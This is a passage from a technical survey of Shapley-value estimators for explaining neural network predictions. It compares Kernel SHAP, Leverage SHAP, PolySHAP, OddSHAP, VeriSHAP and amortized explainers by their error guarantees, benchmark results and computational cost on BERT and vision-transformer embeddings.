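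The rules differ greatly when $n$ is large. BERT-base, a widely used text encoder, produces embeddings with 768 coordinates. If each coordinate is a player, about 14% of Kernel SHAP's masks have exactly one player present or exactly one absent, compared with about 0.3% under leverage sampling. Every draw has the same leverage under leverage sampling, but in Kernel SHAP's sample each of these masks has only about 2% of the average leverage, while a mask with half the players present has about 3.6 times the average. Kernel SHAP therefore uses many evaluations on coalitions that barely affect the fit, which then depends heavily on the rest.

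### What the guarantee covers, and the role of γ

Let $R$ be the weighted squared error that remains in the full regression when the scores are the true Shapley values. It measures what an additive formula cannot reproduce. Musco and Witter prove that Leverage SHAP needs about

$$m = O\!\left(n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)$$

evaluations for its scores to have an error of at most $(1+\varepsilon)R$ on the full regression, with probability $1-\delta$. For a fixed probability, this is the order of $n\log n + n/\varepsilon$.

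About $n \log n$ coalitions provide enough information about every way the scores can differ, with the logarithmic factor allowing for unlucky draws. The other $n/\varepsilon$ coalitions average out the part of $v$ that the additive formula does not capture.

A small excess over $R$ also means that the scores themselves are close to the truth. The squared distance between the estimated scores $\tilde\phi$ and the Shapley values is $n$ times the excess, so

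$$\sum_i(\tilde\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 \le \varepsilon n R.$$

To express this as a relative error, Musco and Witter define a quantity $\gamma$, which works out as

$$\gamma = \frac{nR}{\sum_i(\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2}, \qquad \bar\phi = \frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{n}.$$

$\gamma$ is the size of the part of the game that no additive model fits, relative to the spread of the Shapley values. The squared error divided by $\sum_i\phi_i^2$ is then at most $\varepsilon\gamma$.

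In the three-coordinate example, the fitted formula is off by 0.5 on four of the six coalitions, each with weight $1/6$, so $R = 1/6$ and $nR = 1/2$. The Shapley values $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$ have mean $4/3$ and their squared deviations sum to $7/6$, so $\gamma = 3/7 \approx 0.43$.

Error grows with $\gamma$ because the regression cannot separate interactions from additive effects on a small sample. In the two small samples tried earlier for this head, one fit assigned all the value of the product $z_1z_3$ to player 3 and the other assigned it all to player 1, although each fit matched its own coalitions perfectly. Only averaging over many coalitions gives the correct split.

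If the game is exactly additive, $\gamma$ is 0 and there is nothing to average out, so $n-1$ independent coalitions give exact scores (767 for a linear head on 768 coordinates).

Musco and Witter tested whether $\gamma$ matters in practice or only in the proof. They constructed games with 10 to 16 players and chosen values of $\gamma$, and the relative errors of Kernel SHAP, its optimized version and Leverage SHAP all rose with $\gamma$. On four real datasets with 4 to 12 features, the median $\gamma$ was between 0.14 and 0.40. The exact calculation requires every coalition, which is infeasible for 768 coordinates, but a user can still estimate $R$ from the fitted formula's prediction error on coalitions not used in the fit.

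The guarantee does not give the exact number of samples needed, because the $O$ notation hides a constant factor. It also limits only the total error, not the error of each score. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a score of 10 and the others each have 0.1. A relative squared error of 0.01, spread evenly, gives a typical error of 0.037 per score, which is 0.4% of the largest score but 37% of each of the others. Musco and Witter show why no efficient method can guarantee that every score is accurate to within a constant factor. If $v$ might be zero on all coalitions except one, an algorithm would have to find that coalition among $2^n$ to know whether its members' scores are zero.

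### Measured error on tabular data

Musco and Witter compared the estimators on eight tabular datasets from the SHAP library. They trained boosted decision trees, for which the Tree SHAP algorithm calculates exact Shapley values quickly. They then measured the relative squared error over 100 runs at budgets from $5n$ to $160n$. For the Communities dataset, which has 101 features in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the errors at $m = 10n$ were as follows.

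| Method | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Kernel SHAP | 0.0578 | 0.0876 | 0.139 |
| Optimized version in the SHAP library | 0.00879 | 0.0161 | 0.0301 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00575 | 0.00916 | 0.0213 |

The square roots of the medians give a typical error of about 30% of the overall size of the Shapley values for basic Kernel SHAP, 13% for the library version and 10% for Leverage SHAP. Most of the library version's advantage over the basic one comes from paired sampling.

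Leverage SHAP had half the squared error of the library version, averaged over all the budgets at which neither method was exact. This average includes very large reductions on datasets with few features. On the four datasets with the most features, whose feature counts are closer to the size of an embedding, the reduction averaged about 35%.

For 768 players, the budgets in the experiment correspond to these counts:

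| Budget | Coalitions for $n = 768$ |
|---|---|
| $5n$ | 3,840 |
| $10n$ | 7,680 |
| $160n$ | 122,880 |

The smallest number of coalitions, $10n$, is slightly above the SHAP library's default for that many players. If the $1/m$ rate holds, going from $10n$ to $160n$ cuts the squared error by a factor of 16 and the typical error by a factor of 4.

These counts are extrapolations, because the experiment tested neither neural networks nor embeddings of 768 coordinates. The trees had a maximum depth of 4, so the model is a sum of terms that each involve at most four features. A network can have interactions among more features, so its $\gamma$ could be larger, and then the same multiple of $n$ would give a larger error. A linear head would give a smaller error than the trees, since its $\gamma$ is zero.

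Testing estimators on a network is harder because exact values generally require evaluating every coalition. Liu and colleagues computed exact values for a vision transformer by dividing small images into 16 patches, which form 65,536 coalitions. They tested estimators with up to $200n$ evaluations, or 3,200 for $n = 16$. This provides a true reference for a real network, but only for a game with 16 players.

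### Guarantees for Kernel SHAP itself

When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, they knew of no strong guarantee for Kernel SHAP with a finite number of samples. Tyler Chen and colleagues have since provided one in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (NeurIPS 2025). Musco and Witter say that this framework includes both Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP.

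In Liu and colleagues' analysis of a related problem, the leading error term is $V/m$, where $V$ depends on the sampling rule and on the misfit of the additive formula. For the three-coordinate head, $V$ is the 1 in the $1/m$ above. With $n$ fixed, $V/m$ becomes an accurate approximation of the error as $m$ grows, but in practice $m$ is far smaller than $2^n$, and the omitted terms could be large. Liu and colleagues prove that, if $v$ is bounded and $V$ is of the order of $n$, these terms become negligible once $m$ is of the order of $n\log^4 n$ for Kernel SHAP and $n\log^2 n$ for Leverage SHAP.

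These bounds show when $V/m$ is a reliable estimate of the error, but the error may still be large if $V$ is large. They also apply to a version of the regression with a small penalty on the squared coefficients, which keeps the regression solvable when the sample has too little information.

For $n = 768$, the ratio between the two bounds, $\log^2 n$, is about 44. Kernel SHAP does not necessarily need 44 times as many coalitions, because both bounds are sufficient conditions with unknown constants, and the measured differences between the methods are much smaller. The ratio arises because Kernel SHAP's draws have unequal leverage. The proof depends on the largest leverage in the sample, which grows like $n \log n$ under Kernel SHAP's rule and like $n$ under leverage sampling.

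### Unstable rankings for text classifiers

When exact values are unavailable, a simple check is to run the estimator several times and see whether the results agree. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* for two classifiers based on BERT. One labeled reviews from the Yelp-Polarity dataset as positive or negative, and the other identified the logical relation between two sentences from the MNLI dataset. The players were tokens, the words and word fragments that the network reads. For 500 examples from each dataset, the researchers ran Kernel SHAP with five random seeds and compared the resulting token rankings.

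| Samples | Rank correlation, reviews | Shared top 5, reviews | Rank correlation, sentence pairs | Shared top 5, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |

Yang and colleagues describe 25, 200 and 2,000 as typical sample sizes in earlier work. With 200 samples, two runs on the same review shared on average only about one of their five highest-ranked tokens. Even with 8,000 samples, which took about two minutes per review on an A100 GPU, more than one of the five differed.

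The results look much worse than those for the tabular data, even though 2,000 samples for a review of 100 tokens would be $20n$, twice the budget in the Communities table. Part of the difference arises because rank correlation depends on the order of all the tokens, and if many scores are near zero, small errors can rearrange them. The disagreement about the top five is more serious, because a user would report those tokens as the explanation.

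Yang and colleagues found that rankings became less stable as texts grew longer, with a marked decline even at 20 tokens. They attribute this to the fact that individual words and short phrases can change a text's label, and a limited sample may miss the combinations that matter. This would mean strong interactions and a high $\gamma$, although they did not measure $\gamma$.

In the experiments, a small average difference between scores did not imply similar rankings. With 25 samples on the reviews, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to 0.00, but the rank correlation was only 0.04. When all the scores are close to zero, two runs can give each token nearly the same score and still rank the tokens in unrelated orders. A user who needs a ranking should therefore check the ranking directly.

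The 2023 study used basic sampling on an older network, so its figures may not apply to newer estimators. Repeating a run with several seeds is still a useful test for any estimator.

### Estimating the error of one explanation

Covert and Lee proposed a way to decide during a run whether it has used enough coalitions. The software stops when the largest standard deviation among the scores falls below a chosen fraction $t$, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Because variance falls as $1/m$, the software can also forecast how many coalitions it will need. If $\sigma_i^2/m$ is the variance of score $i$, the forecast is

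$$\hat m = \frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i \sigma_i}{\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i}\right)^2.$$

In their tests, the forecasts were too high at first and improved as samples accumulated.

For the three-coordinate head, the largest $\sigma_i^2$ is about 0.42 and the gap between scores is 1.5. With $t = 0.01$, the forecast is about 1,850 draws, although the game has only eight coalitions. The draws are independent, so the same coalitions repeat in slightly uneven proportions. Evaluating each coalition once would give the exact answer, which is why the library version and Leverage SHAP sample without replacement.

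The rule requires an estimate of the variance. For the original Kernel SHAP, Covert and Lee suggest splitting the coalitions into several smaller runs, measuring how much their scores differ, and scaling the variance down to the full sample size. This is harder with 768 players because each smaller run needs at least 767 coalitions for a unique solution, and near that minimum its errors are larger than the $1/m$ rate implies. A budget of $10n$ coalitions allows five runs of $2n$, which would probably overstate the error of the combined estimate.

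A bootstrap can estimate the error without the smaller runs. It repeatedly resamples the coalitions already evaluated, refits the regression each time and measures how much the scores vary. This needs no further model evaluations, but the ordinary bootstrap assumes independent draws, so it can be wrong when coalitions are sampled without replacement. Aanes (2026) points out in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* that it reports a positive variance even after the software has evaluated every coalition, because each resample leaves out some coalitions and repeats others. The Shapley values are exact at that point, so their true variance is zero.

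To correct this, Aanes uses methods from finite-population survey sampling. If coalition $k$ had probability $\pi_k$ of entering the original sample, the number of times it appears in a bootstrap sample should have mean 1 and variance $1-\pi_k$. A coalition that was certain to enter then appears exactly once in every bootstrap sample and adds no variance. Aanes introduces the Symmetric bootstrap, which has this property, and compares it with the earlier Doubled half bootstrap. In two simulations on life expectancy data, the Symmetric bootstrap performed as well or better.

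With 768 players, the correction matters for few coalition sizes. There are 768 coalitions with one player present and 768 with one absent, so a budget of 7,680 could include them all. But there are 294,528 coalitions of two players, and the budget would cover only a small fraction of them. For nearly all sizes, $\pi_k$ is so close to zero that sampling with and without replacement give almost the same variance.

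## Estimators that need fewer evaluations

Paired sampling is a simple way to get a more accurate explanation from a fixed number of evaluations. For every coalition it draws, the software also evaluates the complement. The three-coordinate head $h(z) = z_1 + 2z_2 + z_1z_3$, with exact scores of $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$, is small enough to show the effect with four evaluations besides those of the empty and full coalitions.

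Suppose that the four coalitions are {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2}, with values 1, 2, 0 and 3. They have equal weights, and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 4 - \phi_3$, so the regression minimises

$$(\phi_1 - 1)^2 + (\phi_2 - 2)^2 + \phi_3^2 + (\phi_3 - 1)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3 = 4.$$

Without the constraint, the minimum would be at $(1, 2, 0.5)$, which sums to 3.5 instead of the required 4. The constraint adds the missing 0.5 by raising $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ by 0.2 each and $\phi_3$ by 0.1, giving $(1.2, 2.2, 0.6)$. $\phi_3$ rises less because it appears in two squared terms, so changing it increases the squared error more. Player 2's score is wrong even though player 2 adds exactly 2 to every coalition.

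Now take the two complementary pairs from the earlier example, {1} with {2, 3} and {2} with {1, 3}. The regression minimises

$$\big[(\phi_1 - 1)^2 + (\phi_1 - 2)^2\big] + 2(\phi_2 - 2)^2,$$

so $\phi_1 = 1.5$ and $\phi_2 = 2$, and the constraint gives $\phi_3 = 0.5$. All three scores are exact.

Musco and Witter measured the effect of pairing on real data by switching off parts of Leverage SHAP, and found that it cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size. Since squared error falls as $1/m$, an unpaired run would need about four times as many evaluations to match a paired one. The SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP already uses pairing, so a newer estimator has to improve on Kernel SHAP with pairing.

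### Why complements help

Write $S^c$ for the complement of $S$. A pair gives two estimates of the total score of the players in $S$: the value that $S$ adds to the empty coalition, $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$, and the value that the full coalition loses without $S$, $v(N) - v(S^c)$. The coalitions in a pair have equal weights, so the regression aims for the average,

$$\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i \approx \frac{v(N) - v(\emptyset)}{2} + \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}.$$

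Only the difference between $v(S)$ and $v(S^c)$ affects the fit. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves that the Shapley values themselves depend only on this difference. Any game is the sum of an odd part and an even part,

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2},$$

and the Shapley values of the even part are all zero.

To see why, take a coalition $S$ without player $i$, and let $T$ contain every player outside $S$ except $i$. Then $T \cup \{i\}$ is the complement of $S$, and $T$ is the complement of $S \cup \{i\}$. In an even game, a coalition and its complement have the same value, so player $i$'s contribution to $T$ is the negative of its contribution to $S$. If $S$ has $k$ members, $T$ has $n - 1 - k$, and the Shapley formula gives coalitions of these two sizes the same weight, so the contributions cancel.

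In the example, the odd part is $-0.5$ for {1}, 0 for {2} and $-1.5$ for {3}. Adding 2, half the total output, to each gives the exact scores 1.5, 2 and 0.5.

This calculation works because of what happens to the product $z_1z_3$. In the complementary mask it becomes $(1-z_1)(1-z_3)$, and half the difference is

$$\frac{z_1z_3 - (1-z_1)(1-z_3)}{2} = \frac{z_1 + z_3 - 1}{2}.$$

The product has disappeared and the remaining terms are additive, so a linear regression can fit them perfectly. The same holds for any interaction between two players, which explains Mayer and Wüthrich's earlier result that pairing gives exact scores when no more than two players interact at a time.

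In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) extend the result to games with interactions of any size. They prove that paired Kernel SHAP returns exactly the same scores as a paired regression that also has a coefficient for each pair of players. For an embedding of 768 coordinates, paired Kernel SHAP therefore avoids fitting 294,528 extra coefficients, which would take at least as many coalitions to determine.

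Interactions among three players still cause sampling error, because the odd part of $z_1z_2z_3$ contains the three-way product. Four-way products drop out of the odd part, leaving only terms of at most three players. Fumagalli and colleagues found in experiments that adding four-way terms to a paired regression with three-way terms changed nothing, and conjectured a similar pattern for every odd order. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves the conjecture.

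Pairing also has a drawback, since $m$ evaluations provide only $m/2$ independent observations. With a linear head, the second member of each pair adds no information, because $v(S^c)$ follows from $v(S)$ and the values of the full and empty coalitions. Determining 768 scores then takes 767 pairs, or 1,534 evaluations, whereas 767 unpaired evaluations would be enough. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* notes that pairing is therefore not guaranteed to help, although it outperformed unpaired sampling on every game in the paper's comparison.

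Permutation sampling can also be paired, by running each walk once forwards and once backwards. The earlier walk, in the order 1, 3, 2, gave players 1, 2 and 3 contributions of 1, 2 and 1. The reverse order gives them 2, 2 and 0. The averages are again $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$, from the same two pairs of coalitions as before. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single walk and its reverse give exact Shapley values for any game with only two-way interactions. They prefer this method to paired Kernel SHAP because it also recovers additive effects exactly in games where paired Kernel SHAP does not. However, regression had a lower average error in the benchmark of *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, where the squared error of permutation sampling was 3 to 16 times that of Leverage SHAP.

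### PolySHAP: adding interactions to the regression

If three-way interactions cause the remaining error, the regression could include them. PolySHAP does this in four steps.

1. Choose a set of interactions, such as all groups of two or three players.
2. Sample $m$ coalitions, choosing every size with equal probability, and evaluate them.
3. Fit a weighted regression with one coefficient per player and one per chosen interaction. The coefficient of an interaction counts only when all its members are present, and the coefficients must sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
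4. Divide each interaction's coefficient equally among its members and add the shares to their own coefficients.

In the three-coordinate example, suppose the regression includes the interaction between players 1 and 3, and the software evaluates only {1}, {2} and {3}. The fit assigns scores of 1, 2 and 0 to the three players, and the constraint assigns the remaining 1 to the interaction. Splitting that 1 equally between players 1 and 3 gives the exact scores, $(1.5, 2, 0.5)$. If the regression included the interaction between players 1 and 2 instead, the same evaluations would give $(1.5, 2.5, 0)$. The scores from a small sample therefore depend on which interactions the user chooses, but Fumagalli and colleagues prove that they converge to the Shapley values for any choice as the sample grows to include every coalition.

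The tests of PolySHAP covered 15 games with 8 to 101 players and 30 randomly chosen predictions per game. The models included random forests on tabular data, image classifiers with up to 16 image regions as players, and DistilBERT, a small text encoder, on movie-review excerpts of 14 tokens. Budgets ranged from $n + 1$ to 20,000 evaluations, or to every coalition in the smaller games. Without pairing, each higher order of interaction reduced the error once the budget was large enough. With pairing, only three-way terms improved accuracy, as the theory implies. PolySHAP with three-way terms was the most accurate method on five tabular datasets of 8 to 30 features.

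In games with 60 or more players, the gains were modest because the number of interactions grows quickly with the number of players. A regression with all two- and three-way terms has 696 coefficients for 16 players and 171,801 for 101. For 768 players, there are about 75 million three-way interactions alone. Fumagalli and colleagues suggest including only some of the three-way terms, but PolySHAP has no method for identifying which ones matter.

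### RegressionMSR: a tree model with a correction

Decision trees can find interactions without being given a list of candidates. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) uses this property in an estimator called RegressionMSR, which trains boosted trees to predict $v(S)$ from the mask of each sampled coalition. Tree SHAP then quickly computes the exact Shapley values of the trees, without running the original network again.

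The trees imitate the game imperfectly, so their Shapley values are biased. Let $t$ be the value function of the trees. By additivity,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(t) + \phi_i(v - t),$$

and RegressionMSR estimates the last term by sampling. For each player, it compares the average residual $v(S) - t(S)$ over coalitions with the player and over coalitions without it, after suitable weighting. Applied to $v$ itself, this comparison is very noisy. If the trees fit well, the residuals are small, and so is the noise.

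*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* benchmarks the trees with and without the correction on eight games, at about 100 evaluations per player. The correction lowered the squared error on all eight, by factors from 1.4 to 12. The two largest improvements were on DistilBERT and on a dataset with 101 features.

### OddSHAP: selecting interactions with trees

OddSHAP, the estimator that *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* introduces, uses trees only to choose the interactions and leaves the scores to a regression. It writes the game as a sum of functions

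$$\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|},$$

one for each group of players $T$. The function equals 1 if $S$ contains an even number of the group's members and $-1$ if it contains an odd number. If $T$ has an odd number of members, switching to the complement reverses the sign, so $\chi_T$ is an odd function. If $T$ has an even number of members, $\chi_T$ is even and cannot affect the Shapley values. The regression can therefore leave out every group of even size.

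The algorithm draws paired coalitions, fits boosted trees to their values and picks out the odd-sized groups with the largest coefficients in the trees. It then runs the weighted regression on the individual players and the selected groups. By default it allows one coefficient for every ten evaluations, so it selects about $m/10 - n$ groups. If $\beta_T$ is the fitted coefficient of a group, the scores are

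$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

If the budget is below $10n$, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

The benchmark has eight games, with 30 predictions each. Two, DistilBERT and a vision transformer with 16 image regions as players, have few enough coalitions to compute exact Shapley values directly. The other six are boosted trees with 15 to 101 features, and Tree SHAP computes their exact values. These are the mean squared errors on six of the eight games. Only errors in the same row are comparable, because the games' outputs have different scales.

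| Model or dataset | Players | Evaluations | Leverage SHAP | PolySHAP, three-way | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 1,705 | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Estate | 15 | 1,722 | $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
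| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | – | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 0.75 | – | 0.56 | 0.13 |

In games with 30 or more players, OddSHAP had the lowest error of the methods that work at any budget when the budget exceeded $10n$. At smaller budgets, it did about as well as RegressionMSR or Leverage SHAP. On the two neural networks, RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP, and both improved on Leverage SHAP by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. PolySHAP's three-way terms did not help on the networks, although they cut the error by a factor of about 1,000 on the Estate dataset.

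The same difference between networks and trees appears with Zhou and colleagues' fractional factorial design, which evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes no interactions among five or more players. It had the lowest error of any method on the Cancer dataset, at $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$, but on DistilBERT and the vision transformer its error was 15 to 21 times that of Leverage SHAP. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* concludes that such interactions are negligible in the tree models but not in deep networks. Large gains on tree benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of similar gains on a network.

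For 768 embedding coordinates, OddSHAP selects no interactions at 7,680 evaluations and matches Leverage SHAP. At 76,800 evaluations, it selects about 6,900 interactions. The benchmark includes at most 101 players, so it is unknown whether OddSHAP would select the right ones here. The regression's running time also grows with the cube of the budget, and the paper recommends capping the number of interactions when budgets are large. When the model being explained is a small head, the regression could take longer than running the head.

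### VeriSHAP: guaranteed bounds

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute ranges that are guaranteed to contain a score, a guarantee that sampling methods cannot give. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, is based on neural network verification, which proves properties of a network's output for whole regions of inputs at once.

VeriSHAP divides the coalitions into branches. Each branch fixes some players as present, fixes others as absent and leaves the rest free. The algorithm lets the mask entries of the free players take any value between 0 and 1 and calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on what the network can output. These bounds limit a player's marginal contribution throughout the branch. If a branch fixes $s$ of the other players, $r$ of them as present, its coalitions together carry a share

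$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{s+1}\binom{s}{r}^{-1}$$

of the weight in the Shapley formula. Multiplying each branch's bounds by its share and adding up gives bounds on the Shapley value. If they are too wide, VeriSHAP fixes one more player in some of the branches and repeats the calculation.

For player 1 of the three-coordinate head, the marginal contribution is $1 + z_3$. Before any player is fixed, it lies between 1 and 2, and so does $\phi_1$. Splitting on player 3 gives two branches, each with a share of $1/2$. The contribution is 1 if player 3 is absent and 2 if it is present, so $\phi_1 = 1.5$, and the algorithm never has to split on player 2. In general, it can stop early wherever the marginal contribution is linear across a branch, which often happens in ReLU networks because their output is piecewise linear. For a linear model, it finishes at the first step.

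VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds for a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with an $8 \times 8$ grid of image regions as players and a baseline of zeros. This game has more than $10^{19}$ coalitions, but the value function is constant across many of them. On networks for tabular data, with 100 background examples, VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 25 features. For a dataset with 60 features, it bounded every score to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but did not reach 1%. It found no tight bounds on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features. For 20 or fewer features, evaluating every coalition was faster.

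Boetius and colleagues also timed Kernel SHAP, using the largest samples that fit in GPU memory. They ran it 100 times per explanation because they could not estimate its variance from a single run.

| Dataset | VeriSHAP, exact values | Kernel SHAP, 100 runs | Kernel SHAP, average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 25 s | 346 s | 3.5 s |
| Default | 133 s | 123 s | 1.2 s |
| Auto | 316 s | 351 s | 3.5 s |

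Timing Kernel SHAP over 100 runs overstates the time it needs, because a bootstrap can estimate the variance from one run. A single run is 7 to 110 times faster than VeriSHAP. However, Kernel SHAP never reached VeriSHAP's accuracy within the available memory.

Runtime also depends on the type of network. On the Mushroom dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network, 199 seconds for one with skip connections and 670 seconds for one with tanh units. VeriSHAP is therefore more plausible for a small ReLU head than for a transformer encoder, though the experiments do not include a head with hundreds of coordinates.

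For now, its main use may be to check other estimators on networks where computing exact values was previously infeasible. Boetius and colleagues used it this way and confirmed that Leverage SHAP is more accurate than Kernel SHAP. The accuracy of RegressionMSR with trees varied widely between datasets, which is a reason for caution about its good results on DistilBERT and the vision transformer.

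### Networks that predict the scores

All the methods so far start from scratch for each input. An amortized estimator instead trains a second network, the explainer, to predict the scores directly from the input. Training takes a lot of compute, but each explanation afterwards takes a single run of the explainer.

FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the explainer on Kernel SHAP's regression problem. As *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes it, the explainer's parameters $\theta$ minimise

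$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x, y; \theta)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ a class, and $S$ a coalition drawn from the Shapley kernel. Kernel SHAP would solve this problem separately for each input, whereas FastSHAP finds one function that does well on average over all of them. It doesn't need any Shapley values for training, only the outputs of the original model on masked inputs.

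Yang and colleagues took a more direct approach for their BERT text classifiers: they trained another BERT model, with a linear layer on top, to reproduce reference scores computed for a set of training texts. They chose permutation sampling with 25 walks to compute these scores. Its token rankings had a correlation of 0.84 between runs on the restaurant reviews, compared with 0.63 for Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples. The trained explainer took less than 50 milliseconds per text, while Kernel SHAP with 200 samples took 3.47 seconds.

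Computing the reference scores took about 184 seconds per review on an A100 GPU. At that rate, scoring the 5,000 training examples that Yang and colleagues found sufficient would take about 255 hours. The explainer starts to save time after about 7,500 explanations if the alternative is running Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples per review, and after about 270,000 if the alternative uses 200 samples. These figures leave out the time to train the explainer. A developer who changes the classifier must also collect new scores and retrain the explainer.

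FastSHAP does not need the reference scores, but it was difficult to train in this setting. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which returns to the BERT experiments, reports that the classifier and the explainer both had to fit in GPU memory, leaving room for only one text at a time and 32 masked versions of it. Training was unstable, and even after an extensive search for good settings it took three days on one A100. The paper argues that an explainer trained this way learns to imitate Kernel SHAP with 32 samples, which is far too few for reliable scores.

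Amortization removes the differences between runs, since a trained explainer always gives the same scores for the same input. These scores can still be wrong, and repeating the calculation can't reveal their error, although it does reveal Kernel SHAP's. Yang and colleagues reduced the error on a particular text by combining the explainer's predictions with permutation sampling on that text, which required more evaluations.

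Later systems apply amortization to other kinds of players. *Fast-DataShapley* trains an explainer to score training examples by their effect on a model's prediction, which avoids retraining the model for many subsets of the data. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains neural operators, which are networks whose inputs and outputs are functions, such as the temperature across a surface. It trains a single explainer on Shapley values computed on grids of several resolutions, and this explainer covers every input function and every output point.

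## What an explanation costs on the whole network and on the head

Better estimators reduce the number of coalitions an explanation needs, but the cost of each coalition depends on which part of the network has to run. With $m$ coalitions, $B$ background examples and a cost of $c$ per model evaluation, one explanation costs

$$C = m \times B \times c.$$

For the whole network, $c$ is the cost of the encoder plus that of the head, $c_g + c_h$. For the head alone, the encoder runs once on the input and once on each background example, and only the head runs on the coalitions:

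$$C_{\text{head}} = (B+1)\,c_g + m B\,c_h.$$

The encoder's term does not contain $m$, so a more accurate head attribution needs no extra encoder passes. If a developer stores the $B$ background embeddings, each further input takes only one encoder pass.

### A vision transformer at both cut points

By default, the SHAP library evaluates $2n + 2048$ coalitions for $n$ players. That is 2,440 for 196 image patches and 3,584 for 768 embedding coordinates.

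One pass through ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that produces embeddings of 768 coordinates, takes about 17.6 billion multiply-adds, while a linear head for ten classes takes only 7,680. The transformer has 12 layers and processes 197 vectors, one for each patch and an extra one that summarises the image. In each layer, a vector passes through weight matrices with about $12 \times 768^2$ entries in total, and each entry takes one multiplication and one addition. Over all layers and vectors this comes to 16.7 billion multiply-adds. Comparing the vectors with one another and reading in the pixels add 0.8 billion.

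With a background set of 100 examples, the costs are:

| | Whole network | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 196 patches | 768 coordinates |
| Coalitions | 2,440 | 3,584 |
| Encoder passes | 244,000 | 101 |
| Head evaluations | 244,000 | 358,400 |
| Multiply-adds in the encoder | $4.3 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Multiply-adds in the head | $1.9 \times 10^{9}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{9}$ |

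The head attribution takes about 1/2,400 as much computation as the whole-network attribution, even though it uses more coalitions. Nearly all of the head attribution's computation is the 100 encoder passes for the background set. Once the developer has stored those embeddings, each further image takes about 20 billion multiply-adds, only slightly more than an ordinary prediction. On hardware that sustains 50 trillion multiply-adds per second, explaining 1,000 images would take about a day on the whole network and less than a second on the head. Moving data would add to both times.

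Explaining the whole network takes much less computation when a single baseline replaces the background set. It then takes 2,440 passes, or about 43 trillion multiply-adds, which is under a second on the same hardware. The head attribution needs only two encoder passes, so explaining the whole network still takes over 1,000 times as much computation. But the difference may not matter to a user who wants to explain only a few images.

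Memory use also differs between the cut points. In 32-bit numbers, the 358,400 masked embeddings take up 1.1 GB, while 244,000 masked images of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 147 GB, so the software has to process the images in batches.

For a small head, running the model no longer dominates the computation. Setting up the regression for 768 players from 3,584 coalitions takes about 2 billion multiply-adds, nearly as many as running a linear head on all the masked embeddings. RAPIDS's *KernelExplainer* runs this part of the calculation on a GPU. This can help with a head, but it does little for a whole vision transformer, where the network's forward passes take almost all the time.

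One run of Kernel SHAP explains every class, because the model can return all its logits for each masked input. The software repeats only the regression for each class, so explaining ten classes takes no more model evaluations than explaining one.

### How the SHAP library uses its default budget

The default is about 12 coalitions per player for 196 players and 4.7 for 768. This ratio falls towards 2 as the number of players grows, and would be 2.06 for the 32,768 sparse autoencoder features mentioned earlier. Accuracy depends on the ratio, so the default gives noisier scores on a larger embedding.

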